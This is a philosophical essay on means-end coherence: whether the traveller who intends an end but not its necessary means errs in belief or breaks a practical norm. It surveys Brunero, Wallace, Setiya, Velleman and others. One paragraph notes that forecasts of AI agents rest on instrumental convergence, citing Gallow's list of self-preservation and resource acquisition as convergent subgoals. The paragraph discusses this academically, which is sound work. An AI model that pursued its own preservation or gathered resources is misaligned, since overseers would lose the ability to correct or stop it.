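# Whether instrumental reasoning is governed by belief coherence or by practical norms

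## What is means-end reasoning, and what is in dispute?

Means-end reasoning, or instrumental reasoning, starts from an end one has and beliefs about how to reach it, and arrives at the means. Philosophers mostly agree that a person can do it badly, but disagree about what kind of mistake the bad reasoner makes. John Brunero gives a simple example in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*. A man intends to travel to New York this afternoon and believes that he will get there only if he intends to buy a plane ticket, but he does not intend to buy one.

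We can see that something is wrong with this traveller without knowing whether the trip is a good idea or whether he is right about the ticket. Cognitivists think the problem lies in his beliefs, and that he resembles someone who accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't draw the conclusion. Their opponents think he breaks a norm on intention and action, and that he would still break it if nothing were wrong with his beliefs.

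### Belief, desire and intention

Beliefs and intentions differ in what philosophers call "direction of fit". A belief represents the world and should fit it, so someone who finds that things are otherwise is under pressure to give the belief up. A person with an intention tries to make the world fit it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, a person intends to go shopping on Wednesday and notices that she has not yet gone. This gives her no reason to drop the intention, and when Wednesday comes, she goes. The entry compares intentions to an architect's blueprints and beliefs to sketches of a building that already stands.

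Desires resemble intentions in this respect, but they do less to settle what a person will do. The traveller can rationally want to spend the afternoon in New York and also want to spend it in San Francisco, knowing that he cannot do both, but he cannot rationally intend both. To intend something is to be settled on doing it, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), following the philosopher Michael Bratman, treats intention as a commitment and not just as one's strongest desire. Intending to do something also differs from expecting to do it, since a man may expect to offend his host tonight without intending to.

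The word "intention" also has several meanings: a plan for later, the further purpose with which someone acts, and the intentional character of what she is doing now. The traveller's intention is a plan for later. Most philosophers accept that a person can have such an intention before taking any step to carry it out. For example, someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. So the traveller can already be at fault this morning, hours before he misses a flight.

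Theoretical reasoning is about what is the case and ends in a belief, while practical reasoning is about what to do and ends in an intention or an action. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (Ratoff 2023) sets out this common-sense contrast in more detail before arguing against it. Theoretical reasoning takes in beliefs and degrees of confidence and yields more of the same, and only norms of evidence and consistency apply to it. Practical reasoning also takes in desires and intentions, yields intentions, and seems to be subject to further norms, such as the one against intending to do two incompatible things. On a narrower conception, which the encyclopedia attributes to Joseph Raz, practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and the change of intention that follows is not reasoning. Even on this conception, a rational person needs some capacity to bring her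 intentions into line with such beliefs, and the traveller has failed to use it.

### The two requirements

Cognitivists hope to explain a requirement on intentions by a requirement on beliefs. Adapted from Brunero, with the timing made explicit, the two are these:

According to the principle of means-end coherence, rationality requires that if you intend to E, and believe that you will E only if you now intend to M, then you intend to M.

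> Belief closure: rationality requires of you that, if you believe P, and you believe that if P then Q, you believe Q.

Belief closure and means-end coherence look alike, and the likeness is a large part of cognitivism's appeal. But belief closure can apply to someone with just a pair of beliefs, whereas means-end coherence applies only to someone who has an intention. The missing attitude that would complete the set of attitudes is also different, since it is a belief under belief closure and an intention under means-end coherence.

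Suppose the traveller's sister is sure that he will fly to New York today, and sure that he will do so only if he intends to buy a ticket. Belief closure requires her either to believe that he intends to buy one or to give up one of her two beliefs, but it does not require her to intend anything. Now suppose that the traveller, too, believes he will be in New York by evening. Belief closure then applies to him as it does to her, and he could satisfy it by coming to believe that he intends to buy a ticket. But people are sometimes wrong about their own intentions, so he might believe this without intending to buy one. Any cognitivist derivation of means-end coherence therefore has to show why he must intend to buy a ticket, and not just believe that he intends to.

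### Which belief the requirement needs

The requirement covers only means that a person believes are necessary for her end. A looser version, on which anyone who intends an end must intend whatever she believes to be a means to it, would be far too strong. Philosophers here use "means" for an action or an intention (buying the ticket), not a tool or resource (the ticket). An action can serve as a means by causing the end, being part of it, meeting a precondition for it, or preventing something that would have blocked it. Most ends have many possible means in this sense, and no one has to intend them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), by Niko Kolodny and Brunero, gives the example of someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there. She can refuse to fly without incoherence, since she may have decided to take a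 cheaper passage by sea.

Even that is too strong, because people need not intend everything they foresee as necessary to their ends. Suppose a dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since she can expect to remove the tooth and hurt the patient whether or not she intends to hurt anyone. But she presumably believes that she will remove the tooth only if she intends to use her instruments, and if she does not intend to use them, she is in the traveller's position. The requirement therefore applies only when someone believes that *intending* the means is necessary.

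Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reports that theorists of means-end coherence have generally accepted this restriction, and sets out John Broome's version, which splits the belief in two. The agent believes that the end would not come about without the means, and that the means would not come about unless she intended it. Broome illustrates the second condition with a man who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six to catch the plane. The man does not need to intend to wake at six, because his neighbour's donkey brays at that time every morning and he believes he will wake then anyway.

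Broome's second condition is still needed even if the requirement is restricted to actions, which would exclude waking up. A case that Broome takes from Frances Kamm shows why. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with a dose of morphine that she believes will kill him as a side effect. She also intends to admit a new patient, and believes that a bed will come free only if she kills someone. Killing is an action, and she believes it is necessary for admitting the new patient. Yet she need not intend to kill, since she expects to kill a patient anyway.

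The person must also believe that they need to intend the means *now*. A new doctoral student knows that she will eventually have to intend to submit the final paperwork. If she does not intend it today, she is not obviously incoherent, because she can trust herself to form the intention when the time comes. The traveller has less time to form his intention, but if he thought he could decide about the ticket at noon and still fly at three, he would not yet be incoherent at breakfast. Raz concludes that real opportunities for means-end incoherence may be very rare.

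Full belief can also fall short of certainty. Suppose someone believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he will not do, but he sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some say he may still intend to arrive on time. The encyclopedia entry suggests that he may rationally have the goal of arriving on time, which is less than an intention. That reply depends on a distinction between goals and intentions, which also matters to the question of whether intending to do something involves believing that one will do it.

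### Three ways out, and the scope of "requires"

The traveller can put himself right by coming to intend to buy a ticket. He can also give up the trip. Or he can revise his belief about the ticket, perhaps because he learns that his employer has already bought one. Each change breaks up the forbidden combination, and for this reason most writers give the requirement "wide scope". Let R mean "rationality requires that", I "he intends", and B "he believes that". Then the wide-scope requirement and its narrow-scope rival are:

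```
Wide:    R[ (I(E) and B(E only if I(M))) → I(M) ]
Narrow:  (I(E) and B(E only if I(M))) → R[ I(M) ]
```

The two versions differ only in the position of R. The narrow version, together with the facts about the traveller's attitudes, implies that rationality requires him to intend to buy a ticket. The wide version implies only that he must not keep his intention to travel and his belief about the ticket while lacking the intention to buy one.

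This matters little in the airline ticket example, but it matters more for a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow version, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend to kill his rival merely because he has that ambition and that belief. One could avoid this result by denying that rational requirements have anything to do with what people ought to do. The wide-scope reply, which Broome did most to establish, lets one keep the connection by saying that the ruler ought to give up his ambition, revise his belief, or intend the killing. He clearly ought not to choose the last of these.

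A defender of narrow scope might weaken the claim, so that intending an end gives a person only *a reason* to intend the means. Jonathan Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that this makes the claim too weak. His example is someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she must stand in line to ride it, but does not intend to stand in line. She has definitely gone wrong, and the weakened principle does not explain how, because there is nothing wrong with leaving undone something you have some reason to do if you have better reasons not to do it.

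Wide scope has difficulties too. Suppose the ruler *cannot* give up his ambition or change his mind about his prospects. Then he can comply only by intending the killing. If people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, he ought to intend it after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes two replies. One can reject the principle that "ought" passes from ends to necessary means, which faces counterexamples of its own. Or one can hold, as Bratman does, that the reason to be coherent lapses when a person can no longer revise his ends.

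Another objection is that the ways of escaping the forbidden combination are not equally good. If the traveller stops believing that he needs a ticket just because buying one is a nuisance, he escapes it, but he seems less rational than if he had bought the ticket or stayed at home. The wide-scope requirement does not distinguish between these responses. A wide-scoper can answer that the traveller violates a different norm by dropping a belief without evidence against it. That seems right, but it means that means-end coherence is only part of what makes a response to his situation rational. Any account of means-end coherence, cognitivist or practical, has to fit with the other norms that apply at the same time.

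### Coherence is one question, reasons another

Whether the traveller's attitudes fit together is a different question from whether he has reason to go to New York. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry separates the two with the case of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her attitudes cohere if she intends to mix the bottle's contents with tonic and drink the mixture, but she has no reason to do so if reasons depend on the actual facts. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, and therefore intends to press the button, may be entirely coherent, but anyone who thinks reasons depend on what is really of value will say he ought to intend neither. Another example is someone who knows she should abandon her plan to kill her boss but instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to do it. She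 goes against her own judgment of what she ought to do, yet she still seems to satisfy *some* requirement that she was violating before.

Way says that what someone ought to do depends on the facts of her situation, some of which she may not know, while what rationality requires of her depends only on her attitudes. The wide-scope view once seemed able to unite the two, since rational requirements could simply be those things people ought to do that concern combinations of attitudes. Kolodny challenges this view by asking what reason there is to be coherent, since there must be one if people ought always to be coherent.

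Coherence doesn't always lead people to do something else that they ought to do, as the woman with the poisoned coffee shows. A reason to have a disposition is also not a reason to exercise it on every occasion, so it isn't enough that a general disposition to be coherent may benefit people over a lifetime. Nor does it help to say that coherence is part of having intentions at all. If this means that anyone with intentions is always coherent, the traveller would be impossible, and he seems quite possible. If it means only that they tend to be coherent, it again establishes only a disposition. Kolodny also finds it outlandish to rank tidiness of mind with friendship or knowledge as something worth having for its own sake. Way concedes that these and other objections defeat the claim that people always *ought* to be means-end coherent. He keeps the idea that the requirement constrains combinations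 of attitudes, and looks for another way to ground it in reasons.

None of this makes the traveller rational. Broome insists in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that a person in that state is necessarily irrational. He notes that Raz agrees, although Raz regards a distinct "instrumental rationality" as a myth. Given this agreement, philosophers can dispute why the combination is irrational without first deciding whether anyone has a reason to avoid it.

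### The positions

Cognitivists, among them Gilbert Harman, David Velleman, Jay Wallace and Kieran Setiya, hold that intending involves some belief about what one will or can do, and that requirements on such beliefs explain means-end coherence. (This view is unrelated to cognitivism about moral judgment, which holds that moral judgments can be true or false.) On Ratoff's more radical cognitivism, intentions are simply beliefs about what one will do, means-end reasoning is a kind of inference, and every practical norm reduces to a norm of evidence. Practical accounts treat means-end coherence as a norm of intention or agency in its own right. The best-known is Bratman's planning theory, which starts from the role of intentions as commitments, while Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hold that anyone who wills anything has already committed herself to the norm. Sceptics such as Kolodny side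 with neither camp. He denies that there is a separate demand for coherence as such, and argues that an incoherent person always has some particular attitude that is contrary to reason, or lacks one that reason requires.

Some have thought the dispute matters for AI agents because some forecasts of their behaviour rest on claims about instrumental rationality. The main claim is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists self-preservation and acquiring resources among these subgoals, and tests the thesis with decision theory, which standardly ranks actions by expected utility, the value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* addresses one of the traveller's ways out, abandoning the goal. It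 argues that an agent that does this does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

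## How could coherence of belief explain the demand to intend the means?

If the traveller merely wanted to be in New York, nobody would call him irrational for not buying a ticket. His desires also don't have to be consistent with one another, as his intentions do. So intentions must have some feature that desires lack and that explains the demand for coherence. Cognitivists think this feature is a belief.

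Most philosophers already accept that beliefs should be consistent, and that someone who sees what follows from his beliefs should either accept it or reconsider those beliefs. If intending to do something involves a belief about doing it, these norms apply to everyone who has an intention, and we may not need separate norms for intention. The proposal would also explain why the traveller seems to be contradicting himself, not just being lazy or imprudent.

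The explanation is simplest for intentions that conflict. Suppose the traveller intends to go to New York this afternoon and also intends to go to San Francisco, knowing that he cannot do both. If intending to go involves believing that one will go, he believes that he will go to New York, that he will go to San Francisco, and that he will not do both. These beliefs cannot all be true, which is already enough to make him irrational.

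Wallace's *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001) adds some evidence from weakness of will. People often show great skill in pursuing ends they disapprove of. Someone who has decided, against her better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum may track down the one shop in town that sells it at midnight. If she still intended to buy the rum but did not intend to go to that shop, she would be irrational in the same way as the traveller, even though she thinks she should have stayed at home. So the demand can't depend on her thinking that her end is good. Korsgaard's account makes it depend on this, because it holds that to choose something is to endorse a principle about one's reasons. The demand also doesn't give her a reason to go to the shop. A requirement on combinations of beliefs avoids both problems, because her beliefs about what she will do can conflict whatever she thinks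 of the rum.

Wallace also notes that it is hard to imagine someone violating the requirement on purpose. A person can knowingly do what she thinks is worse, but it is much harder to make sense of someone who knowingly believes what she judges to be false. Violating means-end coherence seems closer to the second case. If the traveller tells us that he knows he has to buy a ticket but does not intend to, we begin to doubt that he intends to go.

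### Intention as a belief about itself

The modern version of the view begins with Harman's essay "Practical Reasoning" (1976). In *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, Harman (1999) summarizes the essay as concluding that anyone who intends to do something believes that he will do it, and that a person's intentions must fit with one another and with his beliefs, just as his beliefs must fit together. He holds that intentions are real psychological states in their own right, not combinations of beliefs and desires.

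A belief that one will do something is obviously not enough for an intention, as the man who expects to offend his host shows. Harman's suggestion is that an intention is partly about itself. The traveller believes that he will go to New York *because of this very state of mind*, whereas the dinner guest thinks he would offend his host whether or not he expected to. This also helps to explain how someone can settle a question about his own future without evidence. Before he made up his mind, the traveller may have had no idea whether he would be in New York tonight, and by making it up he gave himself grounds for thinking so. Harman accordingly holds that practical reasoning can lead a person to an intention only if she is justified in thinking that the intention will lead her to act. (He limits this to positive intentions, as opposed to negative and conditional ones.)

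The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a difficult case for this account. An insomniac is convinced from long experience that he will not sleep, and he knows that this conviction keeps him awake. He therefore believes that he will stay awake because of this very belief. But he doesn't intend to stay awake, and he badly wants to fall asleep. So a belief can refer to itself in the way the account requires and still not be an intention.

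Harman distinguishes the insomniac's belief from an intention by the reasoning behind it. Theoretical reasoning directly modifies beliefs, while practical reasoning directly modifies intentions. The insomniac reached his conclusion by theoretical reasoning about what usually happens to him at night. Setiya distinguishes the two by what they do. On his view, an intention is a belief that also motivates, as a desire does. The insomniac's belief keeps him awake by worrying him, but it doesn't motivate him to do anything.

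Neither answer treats intention as an ordinary belief. Harman's answer assumes a difference between practical and theoretical reasoning that a thoroughgoing cognitivist would want to explain. But Harman was never a thoroughgoing cognitivist, and he later wrote in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that the differences between the two kinds of reasoning count against trying to reduce one to the other. Setiya's answer makes motivation part of the intention.

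I don't think the insomniac threatens the cognitivist account of means-end coherence, because that account requires only that a belief accompany the intention. In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark describes Velleman and Setiya as identifying intentions with beliefs. Clark then defends a view on which anyone who intends to act believes that she will, although the intention is not even partly that belief. This view would support the cognitivist account just as well as identifying intentions with beliefs would.

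### Why a missing means would matter to a believer

According to Harman, a person reasoning either theoretically or practically tries to make their whole view more coherent, and a view is more coherent when more of it is explained. The traveller expects to arrive in New York that day, but nothing in his view explains how he will get there. If he forms an intention to buy a ticket, he can explain his arrival.

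Velleman tries to explain why anyone would care about such a gap. His *Practical Reflection* (1989) begins with a man walking up Fifth Avenue who realises that he does not know what he is doing there, and stops until he can remember. Velleman thinks this reveals a desire at work in everything we do, to know and understand what we are doing. Once a person expects to do something, she has a motive to do it, since doing it will prove her right about herself. Her expectation therefore tends to make itself true, and for Velleman an intention is an expectation of this kind. Practical reasoning then aims at doing what one can make sense of. The traveller, who expects to be in New York but is doing nothing to get there, doesn't make sense to himself, and he can fix this by buying a ticket or by ceasing to expect to go.

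Velleman also argues that without the belief there would be no demand to explain. Suppose he intends to fly to Chicago next Tuesday but has no view on whether he will go, because he knows he often forgets trips he has planned. He may well waste a ticket, so it would seem more sensible to weigh it against other uses of the money than to have to buy it. Brunero agrees that he needn't buy the ticket, but points out that means-end coherence never required him to, since it has wide scope and he can comply by giving up the trip. Someone who is sure he will go and then finds that the fare is more than the trip is worth can comply in the same way. So Velleman's example doesn't show that the requirement lapses when the belief is missing.

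Setiya's *Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason* (2007) is less ambitious. It does without a general aim of self-understanding and tries to derive the demand for means-end coherence from the ordinary norms of belief, given that intending involves a belief. Any attempt of this kind has to show that anyone in the traveller's position has faulty beliefs, and that he can correct them only by changes that also make him means-end coherent. The three main ways of doing this differ in how much belief they include in an intention.

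### Starting from "I will"

According to the strong belief thesis, intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. The traveller intends his end, so he believes that he will achieve it. He also believes that he will achieve it only if he intends the means. Belief closure then requires him either to believe that he intends the means or to give up one of the first two beliefs.

```
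1. I will travel to New York.                     [from his intention]
2. I will travel to New York
   only if I intend to buy a ticket.              [his belief about the means]
3. So I intend to buy a ticket.                   [by belief closure]
```

Suppose he stops believing that he will travel. By the strong belief thesis, he then no longer intends to travel, so he has resolved the incoherence by giving up his end. If he instead stops believing that he needs to intend to buy a ticket, he has resolved it by revising his belief about the means. These are two of the three ways to restore means-end coherence, and the cognitivist can explain both without appealing to any norm on intention.

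The remaining way is to come to believe that he intends to buy a ticket, and this helps only if he does intend to. So besides the strong belief thesis and belief closure, the derivation needs a premise about how well people know their own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes two candidates. One is that people are never wrong when they believe they have an intention. The other, which Setiya adopts, is that such a belief can be false but is then irrational. That needs a special argument, because a false belief is not usually incoherent.

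Identifying intentions with beliefs is not enough to avoid the premise, even if it means that a norm on beliefs could require an intention directly. The third line is the belief that the traveller *has* the intention to buy a ticket. The intention itself would be a different belief, namely that he will buy a ticket because of this very belief. If we changed the second line to "I will travel to New York only if I buy a ticket", belief closure would give him "I will buy a ticket". But he might believe this on evidence about his own habits, much as the insomniac believes that he will stay awake, without having settled on buying one. So a cognitivist who identifies intentions with beliefs still has to explain why the traveller must hold the belief in the way that makes it an intention.

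The other weak point is the strong belief thesis. Critics reject it because people seem to intend difficult things, such as lifting a very heavy log, without believing they will succeed.

### Starting from "It is possible"

Wallace regards the strong belief thesis as controversial and also unnecessary. He assumes only that someone who intends to do something believes that it is possible for him to do it. Here again intentions differ from desires. I can want global warming to stop immediately while believing that this is impossible, but nothing I did would count as intending to stop it immediately. Applied to the traveller, Wallace's version has three beliefs, all of which he already holds:

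```
1. It is possible that I travel to New York.      [from his intention]
2. It is possible that I travel to New York
   only if I intend to buy a ticket.              [his belief about the means]
3. I do not intend to buy a ticket.               [from self-awareness]
```

Wallace considers these beliefs inconsistent. The traveller can remove the inconsistency by giving up the belief that the trip is possible, but then he no longer intends to make it. He can also revise his belief about the means, or form the intention to buy a ticket and so stop believing that he lacks that intention.

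The derivation requires that intending something involves believing it possible, and that beliefs should be consistent. It also requires the traveller to be, in Wallace's phrase, "minimally self-aware", so that he notices that he doesn't intend to buy a ticket. Wallace also assumes that it is rational for someone to believe he has an intention if and only if he has it. He defends this on the ground that our intentions about the future are readily accessible to us. Rationality can hardly require us to be aware of everything we don't intend, since the list is endless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry allows that it might require this awareness when a person's end depends on the missing intention.

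Wallace uses "possible" to mean something like "possible given what I am taking for granted", rather than logically or physically possible. He believes that he will reach campus by eleven only if he sets out in his car by half past ten, while admitting that a helicopter *could* land at 10:50 and take him there. He has no reason to expect this, and he deliberates as if it won't happen. He also sets aside things he could do but considers out of the question, such as stealing his neighbour's car. Very few means are strictly necessary for anything, so an advantage of this reading is that the requirement still covers ordinary cases.

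The premise is still open to doubt. Someone might intend to go shopping this evening without knowing whether the only mall in town is open. He believes neither that he can go shopping nor that he can't. Brunero, who gives this example, admits that this may be poor planning, but it seems possible to plan poorly in this way.

His main objection is to the form of the second belief. Let N stand for "I travel to New York", T for "I intend to buy a ticket", and ◇ for "it is possible that". There are two ways of understanding the belief that the trip is possible only with the intention to buy a ticket:

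```
Wallace:   ◇N → T
Brunero:   not ◇(N and not T)
```

On Wallace's reading, the traveller believes that if the trip is possible, then he intends to buy a ticket. This is inconsistent with his other two beliefs, that the trip is possible and that he does not intend to buy a ticket. On Brunero's reading, he believes that he cannot make the trip without intending to buy a ticket, and the three beliefs are consistent. Similarly, suppose Hank isn't going to Nashville and isn't going to Tennessee. He could go to either, but he can't go to Nashville without going to Tennessee. All of these things can be true together.

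Brunero's reading seems right. If Wallace's were correct, the traveller could reason from "I do not intend to buy a ticket" to "It is impossible for me to travel to New York". But he should conclude only that he *won't* travel to New York, since he still could if he decided to buy a ticket. Nor would it help to say that intending to travel involves believing it possible to travel without intending to buy a ticket. That belief would contradict his belief about the means whether or not he intended to buy a ticket, so it couldn't explain what is wrong when he doesn't.

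A better reply uses Wallace's sense of "possible", in which something is possible for a person when nothing they believe rules it out. The traveller believes that he does not intend to buy a ticket and that he won't get to New York without this intention. Together these beliefs rule out the trip, so it is not possible in this sense and the inconsistency returns.

But the premise about intending is now doubtful. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, imagines a student who intends to pass a test, believes she must intend to study in order to pass, and does not intend to study. In a wide sense, she can pass, because she could study. If she gave up on the test and said that passing was impossible, we would suspect her of making excuses. In a narrow sense, passing is impossible given her other intentions. Perhaps she knows this and still intends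 to pass. People are sometimes aware of their own incoherence in this way, knowing that what they intend is impossible given their other intentions.

So the claim that we must believe what we intend is possible is plausible only in the wide sense of "possible", but the student's beliefs are inconsistent only in the narrow sense. Wallace could reply that if she thinks passing is impossible in the narrow sense, she does not really intend to pass. He already suspects that people who openly refuse a necessary means do not have the end. I find this convincing for some flagrant cases, but if it were true of everyone who recognised the problem, nobody could ever know that he was means-end incoherent. Wallace could instead say that a *rational* person believes it possible, in the narrow sense, to do what she intends. But then he would be using means-end coherence to support a premise from which he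 hopes to derive it.

### Conflicting intentions again

Wallace's weaker premise also fails to explain why intentions must be consistent with one another. If a woman intends to go to the game tonight and also intends not to go, she is irrational. On Wallace's view, these intentions involve the beliefs that it is possible for her to go and that it is possible for her not to go, which she can rationally hold together. Bratman raised this objection. It does not apply to the strong belief thesis, on which she would hold the contradictory beliefs that she will go and that she won't.

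A thesis of intermediate strength, held by the philosopher Robert Audi, is that intending to do something involves believing that one is more likely than not to do it. This explains the case of the woman and the game, since going and not going can't both be more likely than not. Brunero shows that the explanation fails when there are more intentions. Suppose a man intends to visit three friends today, but believes that if he visits Ann and Bob he won't visit Carol. He might give each visit a 60 per cent chance. If the visits to Ann and Bob are independent, he has a 36 per cent chance of making both, and so a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one and still being able to see Carol. His estimates are coherent, but he should not intend all three visits.

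If a cognitivist said that the consistency of intentions has a source other than coherence of belief, he would need a norm on intentions, and would give up part of what made his view attractive.

### Ruling out only certain failure

Brunero, although he is a critic of cognitivism, offers a version that keeps Wallace's idea and avoids the word "possible". It rests on what he calls the Very Weak Belief Thesis: someone who intends to do something does *not* believe that he certainly won't do it. So an intention need not involve any belief about success, and only excludes one about failure. Robert Binkley had based an account on a similar idea in 1965. For the traveller it goes like this:

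```
1. I do not intend to buy a ticket.               [from self-awareness]
2. If I do not intend to buy a ticket, I
   certainly will not travel to New York.         [his belief about the means]
3. So I certainly will not travel to New York.    [by belief closure]
```

The traveller holds the first two beliefs but, because he intends to travel, cannot hold the third, that he certainly won't travel. He therefore violates belief closure. He can restore coherence by coming to believe that he certainly won't travel, which ends his intention to travel, by giving up his belief about the means, or by ceasing to believe that he does not intend to buy a ticket. Brunero assumes he will do the last of these by coming to intend to buy one. The derivation therefore depends on belief closure, the Very Weak Belief Thesis, the traveller's awareness that he lacks the intention to buy a ticket, and the assumption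 that he will lose his belief that he lacks it only by forming it. Like Wallace's version, it does not cover someone who hasn't noticed that he doesn't intend to buy a ticket.

The word "certainly" makes the thesis easier to accept, since someone can perhaps intend to attempt something he expects to fail at. But it also narrows what the derivation explains. If the traveller believes, without being certain, that he won't get to New York unless he intends to buy a ticket, then belief closure gives him only the belief that he will not travel there. The Very Weak Belief Thesis lets him believe this and still intend to travel. Yet he is means-end incoherent by the usual description, which requires belief, not certainty. This may not be a serious loss, since the man who sees a very small chance of arriving on time by bicycle is in the same position, and it is disputed whether he is irrational.

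Even this thesis has opponents. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that a person can be as certain as possible that he will do something and yet intend not to do it. A man hanging from a ledge intends to hold on but is certain that he will have to let go. A prisoner intends not to give in under torture but is certain that he will give in. St Peter intends not to deny Christ but is certain that he will, because Christ has told him so. Brunero points out that each of them can do what he intends for a while and is certain only that he will fail eventually. If the man on the ledge intends to hold on for as long as he can, he is not certain that he will fail to do so. He is a counterexample only if he intends to hold on for longer than he can, and it is not obvious that he does.

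I think this is a fair answer to the ledge example, but it works less well for St Peter. He intends not to deny Christ at all, rather than just to remain loyal for as long as he can. One would have to say that he only hopes he won't deny Christ, or that he doesn't quite believe the prediction that he will.

Brunero also gives two positive arguments, both based on what intentions do. First, forming an intention settles a question so that we needn't keep deliberating about it, and it is hard to see how someone could settle on a course he is certain he won't take. Second, intentions guide further planning. A man who intends to write a paper will plan to fetch the library book he thinks will help and not the one he thinks useless. But if he is certain he will never write the paper, every book is useless for this purpose, and he has no basis for planning to fetch any. These arguments show that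 an intention accompanied by certainty of failure couldn't settle questions and guide planning as intentions usually do. It doesn't quite follow that such an intention is impossible, and Richard Holton, who accepts Anscombe's examples, describes such cases as irrational but possible.

### How many norms does this save?

Brunero considers this the best cognitivist derivation available because it assumes the least about what an intention involves. But it is even worse than Wallace's at explaining why conflicting intentions are irrational. A woman with no view about whether she will go to the game satisfies the Very Weak Belief Thesis both for going and for not going. The weaker belief theses are easier to defend than the strong one, but they explain only the demand to intend the means, while the strong thesis also explains the demand not to have conflicting intentions.

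There are other practical requirements besides means-end coherence. It seems irrational to believe that one ought to do something and not intend to do it, and according to Brunero nobody has explained this by norms on belief. There may also be rational requirements on preferences and on taking means that are helpful but not necessary. Wallace concedes much of this. He grants that it may be a good idea to start tomorrow on a conference paper due in the summer, even though this is not strictly necessary, and he thinks norms of this broader kind probably apply only to ends a person endorses. His derivation is meant to cover only the core of instrumental rationality. So if cognitivism is to replace two sets of norms with one, it has much left to explain, and some other theory might explain means-end coherence together with these other requirements.

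The norms of belief are also disputed. Raz doubts that people with inconsistent beliefs always ought to change one of them. Someone puzzled by the paradox of the heap accepts that one grain of sand is not a heap, that a million grains are, and that adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. He knows these can't all be true, but there may be no particular one he ought to give up. If Raz is right, a cognitivist who traces the traveller's mistake to inconsistent beliefs still has to explain what is wrong with having them.

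## Does intending to do something involve believing that you will?

Someone who accepts the norms of belief can still reject the cognitivist derivation that explains the most, because it also relies on the strong belief thesis. This thesis doesn't require certainty. The traveller can believe he will be in New York tonight and admit he might be wrong, just as he might be wrong about where a friend will be. Even so, people often seem to intend things they don't expect to manage.

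### "I am going to"

Anscombe observed that a person who says "I am going to do such-and-such" is very often expressing an intention. The same words also state what will happen. If a woman says "I'm just going to get up" and stays in bed, her husband can ask why she didn't get up, and she can't answer that she wasn't talking about the future. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, take this as evidence that intentions are beliefs, because people express an intention by asserting that they will act, and assertions express beliefs.

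A puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed seems to support the view that intention involves belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" might be true, but it is an absurd thing to say. "I am going to fly to Chicago, but I don't believe that I will" sounds absurd in the same way. Velleman takes this as a sign that if you intend to do something, you believe that you will.

Brunero replies that the argument works only if "I am going to" is the natural expression of every intention. A golfer facing a difficult putt would more naturally say "I am going to try to make it", and she can add without absurdity that she doesn't believe she will make it. One could insist that she intends only to try, but critics of the thesis dispute that.

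Perhaps stating an intention implies the belief, but merely having one does not. Donald Davidson suggested this in passing, and *Why Cognitivism?* develops the idea into a test. Moore's sentence is as absurd to think as it is to say. If intending involved believing, it should also be absurd to decide to climb a mountain without believing that one will reach the top, but this is not obviously absurd. A climber can even say "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it". Marušić and Schwenkler reply that "I intend to" may signal a less than complete intention, just as "I believe it is raining" is a weaker claim than "It is raining".

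Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, gives another reason not to rely much on the wording. A man who always sleepwalks to the store can say before his nap, "I will go to the store today", without expressing an intention. Lennertz concludes that the sentence directly expresses a belief, and that listeners work out from the circumstances whether the speaker also has an intention. If so, the wording shows that people who announce their intentions this way usually have the belief, but not that the intention requires it.

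Marušić and Schwenkler also consider how people settle what they are going to do. A friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding, because she wants to share a hotel room. Although her question is about the future, Daniel answers it by considering whether he would enjoy the wedding, what it would cost, and whether he has an obligation to go, rather than by estimating how often he turns up to weddings. This makes sense if his decision to go *is* his belief that he will, but it would also make sense if he decided to go and then inferred that he would be there. Marušić and Schwenkler allow for such alternatives and claim only that their explanation is the simplest.

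### Planning on success

Velleman's other arguments start from the role intentions play. In his argument about the plane ticket, he overlooked the option of giving up the trip. But he also asks why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he himself has no view about whether he will be there.

Brunero answers that how other people plan around someone's intention depends on whether *they* expect it to succeed, and often they don't. When a basketball player shoots, a teammate who knows that she intends to score gets into position for the rebound. If he took it for granted that she would score, he would run back to defend. The player may go for the rebound herself. Both are planning around the chance that the shot will go in. Audi's thesis, that a person who intends to do something thinks they are more likely than not to do it, allows for both this kind of planning and the kind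 that assumes success.

Some plans, though, need more than a chance of success. Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, describes someone who intends to visit New York next weekend and so arranges to have dinner there with an old friend. He takes it for granted that he will be in New York. The strong belief thesis easily explains this, since the belief comes with the intention. Alonso thinks the traveler could instead *rely* on being there without believing that he will be. The plan would then not require the belief, but opponents of the thesis would need to explain what relying is.

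Velleman also asks why someone who intends to be in Chicago on Tuesday evening, but has no view about whether he will be, shouldn't also plan to have dinner at home that evening. Brunero says that the person can, if dinner at home is a backup. He then intends to eat there *if he stays in town*, which doesn't conflict with his intention to be in Chicago. Confident people make backup plans too, as when a golfer who believes that she will clear the pond still carries a spare ball.

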